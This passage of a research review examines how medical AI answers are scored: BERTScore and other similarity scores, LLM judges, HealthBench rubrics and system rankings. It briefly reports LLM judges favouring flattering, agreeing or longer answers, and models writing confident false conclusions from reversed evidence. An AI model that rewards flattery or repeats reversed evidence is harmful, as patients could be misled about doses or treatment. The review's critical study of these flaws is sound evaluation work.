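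These similarities are invented too, but the real calculation also averages over tokens, so one missing word lowers the score only slightly, even if the word is important. The effect shrinks as texts get longer. If a 75-token reference gives a dose of 5 mg and the answer says 50 mg, the match for that number might fall from 1 to 0.6, which would lower recall by about 0.005.

Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence, but it would make the score worse at detecting when an answer reverses the expert's advice. Each token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. If half of the references contain "not" and one in a hundred contains "warfarin", then "warfarin" gets more than six times the weight of "not".

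*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers altered sentences and recalculated the scores. Scores from BERTScore and similar methods stayed relatively high when researchers negated a sentence but fell after other kinds of changes.

In a medical test, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, gave seven language models the abstracts of the studies behind each of 81 meta-analyses and asked them to write the overall conclusion. They then reversed the factual claims in the abstracts and asked again. The models accepted the reversed evidence and wrote coherent but false conclusions. The average grade from a panel of LLM judges fell from 2.7 to 1.1 out of 5, but the average BERTScore barely changed, from 0.841 to 0.843. For five of the seven models, the false conclusions had slightly higher BERTScores than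 those based on the real abstracts.

No person rated the false conclusions, but that matters less than usual because the experiment was designed to make them false. A bigger reservation is that BERTScore hardly distinguished anything in this study. Conclusions that the models wrote from memory, without any abstracts, averaged 0.839. Any formal paragraph on the right topic seems to have scored about 0.84, so BERTScore's failure is not limited to negation.

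Giving medical words extra weight does not solve the problem. *Clinical BERTScore* (2023) uses a list of medical terms to give those words extra weight when scoring transcripts of clinical speech. The list included "vessel" but not "feeding", so the penalty for transcribing "feeding vessels" as "seeding vessels" was too small. Such a list is also unlikely to include "not", so the penalty for missing a negation could be too small as well.

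There are fewer measured cases of wrong doses in patient answers, but a wrong dose affects the similarity score in the same way as a missing "not". A developer could guard against both errors with a separate check for contradictions between the answer and the reference.

### The favourable result from hospital patients' questions

The best evidence for similarity scores comes from Soni and Demner-Fushman. They used questions that people had posted on health forums about a hospital stay, each paired with an excerpt from a representative hospital note. One person asked whether their 88-year-old mother had really needed antibiotics after a head injury. According to the note, an X-ray had shown that she was developing pneumonia. Clinicians answered each of the 100 questions in at most 75 words, and the 28 systems had the same limit.

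Soni and Demner-Fushman compared the systems' answers with the clinician's answer and with a cheaper substitute, which joined the essential sentences of the note to the question. This table shows how well the resulting rankings matched the medical students' ranking on whether an output answers the question. The last column assumes no ties.

| Score | Reference | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the same order |
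|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.56 | 78% |
| ROUGE-1 | Clinician's answer | 0.44 | 72% |
| AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.39 | 70% |
| BLEU | Note and question | −0.39 | 31% |
| SARI | Note and question | −0.40 | 30% |

AlignScore uses a trained model to compare the meaning of two texts, and SARI is a word-overlap score from research on text simplification. BERTScore with clinicians' answers also agreed best with the students' ratings of the use of general medical knowledge, with a tau of 0.48. Both results held when Soni and Demner-Fushman combined the ratings using a method that accounts for differences in rater reliability (0.52 and 0.55).

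With 28 systems, two unrelated rankings would rarely produce a tau further than about 0.26 from zero, so both the positive and negative results are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between BERTScore and ROUGE-1 is less certain.

Even BERTScore's correlation turned negative when the note replaced the clinician's answer as the reference. Systems that the students rated poorly on answering the question tended to rephrase the note without addressing what the patient had asked, so their answers scored well on similarity to the note. Similarity to the note worked well for a different criterion, whether the answer uses evidence from the note. There, SARI reached a tau of 0.55 to 0.66, clearly above the 0.33 to 0.39 for a score based on which sentences the answer cited.

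A developer therefore can't save money by replacing the clinician's answer with whatever relevant text is available. But 100 short answers from clinicians were enough for this simple method to produce a useful ranking.

The conditions were favourable, however. Every system worked from the same note, which limited how far good answers could differ. The length limit kept verbose systems from standing out. The systems also varied widely in quality, with average similarity to the clinicians' answers ranging from 15% to 36%, which made them easier to rank.

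### Several expert answers to each question

A single reference may miss other good ways to answer. Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *MORQA*, addressed this by collecting medical questions that mostly had answers from two or more experts. Some came with photographs of a skin problem or a wound. The table shows how closely two similarity scores followed experts' ratings of individual AI answers, as Kendall's tau:

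| Questions | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Skin problems, English | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Wounds, English | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| General health, English | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Skin problems, Chinese | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Wounds, Chinese | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Online consultations, Chinese | 0.31 | 0.13 |

BERTScore agreed with experts more closely than ROUGE-L did on every set, but the agreement was modest at best. The best LLM judge did better than BERTScore on all three English sets and about as well on two of the Chinese ones. Yim and colleagues suggest that BERTScore did comparatively better on the Chinese sets because the answers were shorter.

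The rating task probably mattered as well. Practising doctors judged the overall quality of answers to the English skin and wound questions, and they could disagree with the reference answers. For the Chinese questions, one person with medical school training rated whether each answer was factually consistent with the references. Consistency with a reference is much closer to what a similarity score measures, so the Chinese results are weaker evidence about quality.

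Another figure in the study makes BERTScore look worse than it is. On the general health questions, BERTScore had its highest tau but matched experts' verdicts on only 29% of pairs, less than the one-third expected from random guessing. Yim and colleagues counted any score difference below 0.05 as a tie, which probably turned most pairs into ties because BERTScores lie so close together. Tie calibration would give a fairer result.

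Having several references also made it possible to score the experts themselves. For the wound questions, Yim and colleagues held out one expert's answer and compared it with the other two. They compared GPT-4o's answers with all three:

| | Expert's answer | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, English | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| BERTScore, English | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-L, English | 0.44 | 0.45 |
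| Human rating, Chinese | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| BERTScore, Chinese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-L, Chinese | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Experts found nearly all of one another's answers acceptable and rated GPT-4o's lower, especially in Chinese. BERTScore results did not reflect this difference, and GPT-4o scored higher on ROUGE-L. Having a third reference may have raised GPT-4o's scores slightly, but probably not enough to hide a gap as large as the one in Chinese. Among answers that are on topic and competently phrased, similarity to an expert's answer seems to be a poor guide to which ones an expert would accept.

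*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used four human-written plain-language versions of each of 400 medical abstracts as references. Even with four references per abstract, the automated scores generally still correlated poorly with experts' ratings of AI versions. The best systems were about as accurate and complete as the human writers, so the scores would have had to detect fairly subtle differences.

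### Diagnoses that the reference leaves out

The correlations were even lower for suggesting diagnoses. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 parts of 186 hospital progress notes and asked for the most likely diagnoses. It produced 768. Medical raters judged whether each was plausible and specific, and whether the list left anything out. The reference answer was the list of diagnoses in the part of each note the model had not seen.

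None of the ten automatic scores closely matched the raters' judgments. The best was a version of BERTScore that uses SapBERT, a model trained on a large database of medical terms. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.185, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in ranks. The difference from ROUGE-L, at 0.113, was not statistically significant. Versions of BERTScore trained on clinical notes and on medical abstracts had lower correlations than ROUGE-L, at 0.067 and 0.017. Two other scores adapted to medical text had negative correlations of about −0.17.

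This contradicts the hospital study less strongly than it appears to from the numbers. Croxford and colleagues scored individual outputs from one model, while Soni and Demner-Fushman averaged over 100 answers from each of 28 systems. The references also differ. A clinician who answers a specific question usually covers what the patient needs to know, but a doctor's note lists only the diagnoses that the doctor settled on. The model was asked for possible diagnoses, so a sensible one that the doctor had not written down could be rated highly for plausibility and still match nothing in the reference.

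### Longer answers get lower scores

Adding length lowers similarity scores, although many readers vote for longer answers. Suppose that the reference and the answer each have 40 tokens and that every best match is 0.90, so F1 is 0.90. The system then adds 80 tokens of explanation, whose best matches in the reference average 0.50. Recall stays at about 0.90, but precision falls to 0.63 and F1 to 0.74. F1 falls by the same amount whether the new text is padding or a warning that the expert forgot.

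For *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,236 answers from seven language models to general, non-medical questions and sorted them into five equal groups by length. ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to fall as answers got longer, whereas LLM judges tended to give longer answers higher grades.

Arena voters tend to favour the longer of two answers, but BERTScore tends to score the shorter one higher when the reference answer is short. If a doctor writes a 300-word reference, a two-sentence answer loses recall instead.

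The type of question matters even more. Xian and colleagues had people rate 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness, and report these overall rank correlations:

| Questions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, based on Wikipedia pages | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Factual but ambiguous | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Open-ended, from Yahoo! Answers | −0.08 | −0.24 |

A factual question, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, leaves less room for a good answer to differ from the reference. The question of how to cope with long-term back pain is closer to the Yahoo! questions, and a doctor's answer would be only one of many good ones.

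The negative correlations for open-ended questions seem to come mainly from differences between models. Within each model's answers, the correlations averaged slightly above zero (0.06 for ROUGE-L and 0.02 for BERTScore). The overall correlations are probably lower because they pool all seven models, and the models people rated higher wrote answers less like the references. That would be a problem for anyone using similarity to rank systems, though it ranked them well in the hospital study. Answer length could be part of the reason, since the hospital study capped it and this one did not.

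A small medical result fits this pattern. *Precision Grounding* tested AI summaries of genetic variants and found that BLEU, METEOR (another word-overlap score) and ROUGE-L all correlated at about −0.3 with people's ratings of completeness. A more complete summary probably contains more material that isn't in the reference. None of the automatic scores correlated significantly with accuracy.

### Learning to sound like the reference

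A system can also score higher by imitating how the references are written. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, trained Llama 2, an older open model, on a set of 5,000 doctor–patient exchanges and tested it on exchanges from the same set. ChatGPT wrote all the exchanges, including the doctors' replies used as references.

On 84 test exchanges, training raised the model's BLEU score from 0.003 to 0.022 and its ROUGE-L score from 0.170 to 0.206. METEOR also rose, and all three gains were statistically significant. But GPT-4 graded the trained model slightly lower than the original on accuracy, helpfulness, relevance and comprehensiveness. The trained model's average accuracy grade was 2.65 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for the original.

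Sun and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a profound disagreement. GPT-4 graded only 20 exchanges, and none of the differences was significant, so the trained model could be somewhat better or somewhat worse. The study also had no human raters and did not test BERTScore. Still, it illustrates how training can raise word overlap without any visible gain in quality. The model had learned from replies by the same writer as the references, so it could easily have picked up that writer's phrasing.

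The same could happen with real doctors' answers. If one system has trained on a hospital's past replies and the references come from that hospital, the system may score well merely because its answers sound like the references. Developers can reduce this risk by taking references from doctors whose writing none of the systems has trained on.

### Whose judgment these studies used

These studies mostly compare similarity scores with ratings by doctors, medical students or other experts. They do not show what patients or other askers prefer, and none of them measured whether the person who asked was satisfied.

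A score that agrees with experts may not agree with patients at all. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with experts' ratings, and experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with patients', the score's correlation with patients' ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Length is one plausible reason for a low correlation, because many patients say they want more information and a similarity score based on a brief reference penalises answers that provide it.

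### When similarity is defensible

Similarity is easiest to defend for ranking systems on questions with settled answers, when experts wrote the reference answers under the same length limit as the systems. The hospital study came close to meeting these conditions. Even then, a developer should first check the ranking against human ratings of some of the answers, and should not treat small score differences as meaningful. There is much less support for using similarity to approve individual medical answers or to compare open-ended advice, and using it as a training reward would be even riskier.

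Researchers could test, without involving patients, whether a similarity score is safe for medical use. For a few hundred questions with settled answers, doctors would write a reference answer and several other correct answers that differ in wording and length. They would also write a dangerous answer that changes as little of the reference as possible, for example by removing "not" or multiplying a dose by ten. A similarity score would pass on a question only if every correct answer scored higher than the dangerous one. BERTScore would probably fail often, judging by the results for reversed evidence.

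Testing whether similarity predicts satisfaction would require people with questions of their own. Each person would receive an answer from a randomly chosen system and rate how well it met their need. A clinician who had not seen that answer would write the reference answer. About 200 rated answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, though separating the effect of similarity from that of length would require more. Clinicians would also need to mark which answers were unsafe. Otherwise, a score that stays high when an answer reverses an instruction could appear to work well because patients did not notice the error.

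## Whether a language model or a checklist can judge in the reader's place

A language model can detect when two answers share most of their words but give opposite advice, and it can do this for a new question without an expert's reference answer. Similarity scores can do neither, so LLM judging is the most promising automatic scoring method. But even a model that interprets an answer correctly may score it on different qualities from those the reader cares about.

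### Choosing a winner or working through a checklist

Hou and colleagues used a fairly typical prompt to have a model pick the better of two answers. They told the model it was an expert in synthesising scientific literature, asked it to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the use of citations, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because a model may favour whichever answer comes first.

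In rubric grading, a language model decides whether an answer meets each item on a checklist, and software adds up the points. Researchers usually validate this method by checking whether the model and a doctor agree on each item, rather than by comparing scores with overall votes. High agreement shows that the model grades answers much as a doctor does, but not that the checklist covers what the person asking wanted to know or gives its items sensible weights.

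### How well judges predict researchers' votes

Zhao and colleagues built a test called SciArena-Eval from 2,000 of their arena's votes, 500 from each of four broad fields. They left out ties, so guessing would be right half the time. These are some of the results from the version of January 2026:

| Judge | Choices that matched the researcher's vote |
|---|---|
| o3 | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | 64.8% |
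| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 60.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.5% |

By comparison, the second expert in SciArena's separate check agreed with the first 82% of the time overall and 87% on healthcare questions. Each judge's figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the order of the top few is uncertain, but all the judges fall well short of the second expert. GPT-5 came out after o3 and did no better, which suggests that a lack of general ability was not the main reason the judges fell short.

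Inconsistent voting explains little of the shortfall. Under the assumptions used earlier for these votes, a judge that always matched the majority would score 90%, and o3, which scored 65.1%, would have matched the majority on about 69% of pairs.

A better explanation is that the judges had less information. Researchers could open the cited papers, while the judges were given only the question and the two answers. A judge could therefore catch a misreported finding only if the paper had been covered in its training. The judges also weren't told why the researcher had asked, and outside experts have the same problem. A study could measure how much this matters by having askers write down what they need before they see any answers, then running the same judge with and without the note.

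Results from newer judges are hard to compare with these. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), which tests AI memory systems on scientific questions, reports that a Gemini model agreed with a human rater on 77% of blinded comparisons. That figure allows for ties, which probably raised it, and the answers came from different kinds of systems.

The evidence is clearer that judges improve when they learn from experts' earlier decisions. Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, had GPT-3.5 rate answers to biomedical questions. With simple instructions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.26 with experts' ratings, no better than a version of BERTScore trained on scientific papers. After further training on experts' scores from an earlier year, the correlation rose to 0.43. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026),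 in *LitReview Arena*, calibrated a judge on expert votes, which raised the correlation between its ranking of literature-review systems and the experts' ranking from about 0.47 to 0.78.

Some of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the judges lack information about what experts look for. Calibration can supply that information, but a developer has to collect the votes first.

### Where judges' tastes differ from people's

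An overall agreement figure doesn't show what a judge is rewarding. Hou and colleagues looked into this by fitting the same kind of mixed-effects model to researchers' votes in SciArena and to the choices of four open-weight judges. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when it is one standard deviation higher on each feature:

| | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
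|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Citation count | −3.5 | −2.1 | Not significant | Not significant | −12.8 |

All four judges favoured diverse citations about three or four times as strongly as researchers did. They also gave much more weight to content that appeared in only one of the two answers. The judges differed so much from one another on citation count that replacing one with another could change which system wins.

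In SciArena, three of the four judges clearly favored longer answers, while researchers had no reliable preference about length. The exception was Skywork, the only judge trained specifically to predict preferences. An instruction meant to counter the length bias changed at most 3% of each judge's decisions.

Whether the judges' preference for length counts as a bias depends on whether readers share it. In the smaller ResearchQA dataset, the same three judges again favoured longer answers, by 6 to 11 points per standard deviation, but the human annotators favoured them by 21, so removing the judges' preference would have made them less like the annotators.

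The experiments with altered reference lists suggest that the judges respond to what a reference looks like. Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered their preference much more than attaching the titles to the wrong links, although a wrong link is the most serious of these faults for a reader who wants to check a claim. Wrong links lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the four judges. Although a paper dated in the future is obviously an error, incorrect past years lowered preference more than future years did, possibly because older dates made the research look out of date.

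Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested the preferences of four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) more directly, by rewriting answers. They had a language model produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For example, the jargon rewrite of a plain answer about exercise and blood pressure added phrases such as "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

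Across the five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in about 39% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted in more than half of pairs, which is worse than chance. The vagueness result is especially relevant to science because most of those pairs were answers to researchers' questions about language technology, where a reader usually wants specifics.

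When one answer in a pair agreed with or praised the person asking, the three LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A patient who writes that one ibuprofen surely can't hurt needs an answer that disagrees, and these judges might well have marked that answer down for its tone. All three are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Models favoured the version with a list in almost 90% of pairs, but the reward models conflicted with people in only about 15%, because people liked lists too. Some of the models' preferences probably come from people's votes. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Training seems to have turned some slight preferences into strong ones. Bharadwaj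 and colleagues partly reversed this by training reward models on extra pairs in which the altered answer was marked as worse, which reduced the conflict rate from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

A checklist leaves less room for a judge's tastes, because a doctor has already decided what should count. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation.

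Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things a reply should not contain. In examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the highest total possible.

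Suppose a patient asks what to do about a missed warfarin tablet. In this rubric, the last criterion is the real one and the others are invented:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the missed dose if it is still the same day | +8 | Met | |
| Says to skip the missed dose if it is already the next day | +7 | | Met |
| Suggests telling the clinic | +5 | Met | |
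| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +5 | Met | |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | Met | |

The highest possible total is 25. Reply A gets 8 + 5 + 5 − 8 = 10 points, or 40%. Reply B says only to skip the missed tablet and carry on as normal the next day, so it gets 7 points, or 28%. Reply A scores higher even though it gives advice that could cause a serious bleed. Even the maximum penalty of 10 points would lower its score only to 32%.

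*ClinConsensus* (2026) calls this kind of scoring compensatory, since points earned in one place can offset a failure in another. Its own benchmark, for Chinese medical practice, instead requires an answer to meet a threshold of criteria together. Elhassan and colleagues recommend reporting the worst errors separately, and Agnoli and colleagues did so when they used HealthBench questions to test the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the rubric anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

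In the same study, overviews whose statements were better supported by the cited pages were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria. Language models measured both support and accuracy, and errors in either measurement would hide a weak relationship. Still, the result suggests that citation support can't replace a medical checklist.

Compensatory scoring also tends to help long replies, which have more chances to earn points. OpenAI may have recognised the problem. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmarks, lists a later version, HealthBench Professional, with a main score adjusted for length.

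Another criticism, made in *GAPS* (2025), is that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another and does not formally link the points to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. That would make the weights easier to defend, though a guideline is even further removed from a particular patient's reason for asking.

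HealthBench provides little evidence about user satisfaction. Language models generated most of the conversations, so there was usually no real patient for the reply to help. The score measures how much of what physicians wanted to see is in the reply.

### How far the graders agree with physicians

The check on HealthBench's grader compares its decisions with those physicians had already made about whether replies met certain criteria. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" decisions. F1 combines precision and recall, as in BERTScore. Averaging the two scores keeps a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. If 80% of criteria are met, a grader that marks every criterion "met" is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

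*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) gives GPT-4.1's originally reported macro-F1 as 0.709. Two later studies repeated the check:

| | Grader | Grader with physicians | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| *MeditronFO* | Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |

Agnoli and colleagues used a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, used 29,511 judgments from 3,671 conversations. In both studies, the model agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a model can apply a physician's criterion about as reliably as a physician can.

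However, physicians' agreement with one another is a fairly low standard. A perfect match would score 1 and random guessing about 0.5 or a little less, so 0.68 leaves plenty of disagreement about whether a reply meets a criterion. The check also covered only HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are general and apply to many conversations. Most of the 48,562 criteria are specific to one conversation, like the one about doubling warfarin. Those may be easier to grade because they are more concrete, but this check is not evidence of that.

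Graders that agree equally well with physicians can give different scores. The *MeditronFO* study used Gemma to regrade gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with published HealthBench results. On the consensus criteria, Gemma's scores were 6.4 points lower than the published ones. On the full benchmark and its hardest questions, Gemma scored gpt-oss-120b higher at low reasoning effort than OpenAI had reported at high effort. The direction of the difference depends on the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant can't correct it. Developers should compare systems only when the same model has graded all of them.

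### Harm and missing warnings

Language models judge some qualities of medical answers better than others. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human annotators on eight qualities of answers to patients' questions. The models were highly accurate on grammar and on agreement with scientific consensus but struggled with empathy and the extent of possible harm. Judging the extent of harm requires imagining what a patient would do after reading the answer and how badly it could go, so a model that recognises a false statement may still misjudge its consequences.

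People also find some of these qualities hard to judge. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to 100 real patients' questions from a health app. A physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had each answered every question. The raters judged whether each answer was correct and relevant and whether it communicated risks. They rated half of their answers as a whole and the other half one sentence at a time.

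The table shows their agreement as Randolph's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It gives a range for the sentence ratings because Bologna and colleagues analysed them in two ways.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Raters agreed more on correctness when they judged single sentences instead of whole answers, probably because they could check one claim at a time and were less likely to overlook an error. They agreed much less on relevance, since a sentence may make sense only as part of the whole answer. Agreement on risks was low either way. A rater judging risks has to notice when a warning is missing, which can't be seen from a single sentence.

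Sentence ratings also take longer, about 460 seconds per answer compared with 240 for a single overall rating. But rating three sentences instead of six halved the work and gave similar results, with a correlation above 0.8. Rating only some of the sentences is a sensible way to measure average correctness with less effort, but it would be a poor way to approve a particular answer, because a dangerous sentence might be among those left out.

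Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions as the physicians. On correctness and relevance, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Detailed sentence-level instructions improved its agreement less than they improved the physicians', though they may have reduced its bias towards certain lengths.

Risk communication is harder to judge. Physicians agree so little about it that a judge's disagreement with one of them is almost no evidence that the judge is wrong. A checklist may work better here because a doctor decides in advance which warnings the answer needs, and the grader only has to look for them. But a doctor must write a list for every question, so checklists can't be used to monitor new questions as they arrive.

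### The dispute over a comparison in *Nature Medicine*

A peer review published with a June 2026 article shows how much results can depend on the grader. The article, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026), compared leading general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools made for clinicians. The first submitted version used 500 medical exam questions and 500 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 was the only grader, and GPT-5 was among the top systems.

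An anonymous referee, Reviewer 2, objected to the "epistemic circularity" of the evaluation because OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the winning models. Even if GPT-5 had never seen the test questions, the grader might favour its way of communicating or expressing uncertainty. The reviewer added that the lack of a blinded physician evaluation severely weakened confidence in the differences. The journal's editor also asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

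Vishwanath and colleagues accepted the criticism and added such an evaluation before publication. They took 100 questions that clinicians had put to a private GPT system at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each answer received three ratings, which made 1,800 in total. The average scores on a four-point scale were:

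| System | Physicians' average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

Vishwanath and colleagues also replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of three models from different companies, which decided each HealthBench criterion by majority vote. Reviewer 2 called this a reasonable fix but pointed out that the study was also testing the models on the panel. The reviewer wanted the physicians' ratings to be the primary evidence, and the team revised the article to say so. The objection therefore applies much more to the first submission than to the published study.

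The general models scored higher than the clinical tools on both the model-graded benchmark and the physicians' ratings, so model grading seems to have ranked the two groups correctly despite its circularity. But the new evaluation may have favoured the general models in other ways. Its questions came from clinicians who were already using a GPT system and may have phrased their questions to suit it. Vishwanath and colleagues also did not equalise the length or format of the answers, because they consider these part of each product. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, so some of its deficit may reflect presentation more than medical knowledge.

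The safety results were less decisive. The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged harmful content or hallucinations, but with only 100 questions and few flags, this is weak reassurance. In the physicians' optional notes on low-scoring answers, the most common fault was incomplete content, followed by omission of safety-critical information.

All 12 physicians independently ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed only slightly on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Most disagreements were by a single point on the scale, and averaging the scores removed much of that noise from the ranking.

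## Ranking systems, judging single answers and choosing the judges

Automatic scores, like the physicians' ratings in the *Nature Medicine* study, can be noisy on single answers and still rank systems well, provided their errors don't favour one system over another.

### How weak agreement can produce a good ranking

Suppose system A is better than system B, and A's answer gets the higher score on 58% of questions. If errors on different questions are independent, A wins an average of 116 out of 200 questions, with a standard deviation of about 7, and wins the majority about 99% of the time.

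This assumes that readers prefer A's answer every time, so that 58% is also the score's agreement with readers. In practice, the weaker system often gives the better answer. If readers prefer A on a share *r* of questions, and the score agrees with them with probability *a* whichever answer they prefer, the score prefers A with probability

$$q = ra + (1-r)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(r-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

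With *r* = 0.60 and *a* = 0.58, *q* is 0.516. A majority vote over 200 questions then picks A about 67% of the time, and raising that to 99% would take roughly 5,300 questions. Averaging helps a weak score most when one system is clearly better.

In real evaluations, automated scores agree with human assessors much more closely on the ranking of systems than on the ranking of single answers. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which language models list the facts a good answer should contain and check which of them each answer includes. They compared its scores with those of human assessors for 45 entries in a 2024 competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Across 36 questions, the two rankings of the entries had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means they put about 94% of pairs in the same order. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the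 answers to each question separately, the average tau was 0.49, or about 75% of pairs. They called the method "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers".

The figure of 0.89 may be slightly too high, because the assessors started from lists of facts that the models had drafted. On 20 other questions, where people wrote the lists, the system-level tau was 0.73. For single questions, using lists that people had edited and automating only the checking raised the average from 0.49 to 0.66.

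### Errors that favour one system

Now suppose that the score rewards length and that B, the weaker system, writes longer answers. Readers still prefer A on 120 of the 200 questions. Here is how this score compares with the unbiased one:

| | Agreement when readers prefer A | Agreement when readers prefer B | Overall agreement | Expected wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased score | 58% | 58% | 58% | 103 of 200 |
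| Score biased towards B | 50% | 70% | 58% | 84 of 200 |

Both scores agree with readers on 58% of questions, but the biased one ranks the wrong system higher about 99% of the time. Adding questions only makes the wrong result more certain. Agreement on single pairs therefore doesn't show whether a score will rank systems correctly.

In practice, bias seems to be a bigger problem than random error. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, separated the two for several scores. BERTScore picked the worse of two translation systems 10.2% of the time, and bias accounted for 8.6 points of that. ROUGE had a 29.6% error rate on summaries, and bias accounted for 29.4 points. But people's ratings also have a lot of random error, and Wei and Jia estimated that BERTScore compared translation systems as accurately as a human evaluation with 600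 judgments per system.

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Five raters compared six systems' summaries of medical evidence. BERTScore put four of the systems in the same order as the raters did, but it ranked the raters' last choice first and their first choice fifth. As a result, it agreed with the raters on only 7 of the 15 pairs of systems. The raters' ranking was rather uncertain because it came from about 450 comparisons, but chance is unlikely to explain misplacing two systems by this much.

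LLM judges can also go either way. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers on which Chatbot Arena users had voted. The table shows agreement with single votes (Cohen's kappa) and with the voters' ranking of nine systems (Kendall's tau):

| Judge | Single votes (kappa) | Ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
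| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku matched single votes poorly, but 25 of their verdicts were enough to identify the voters' favourite reliably in 22 of 23 pairs of systems. The votes were noisier, and in eight of those pairs it took 50 or more votes to identify the favourite reliably. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to do so in eight pairs and Luna in 16. Opus also ranked an older Claude model fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

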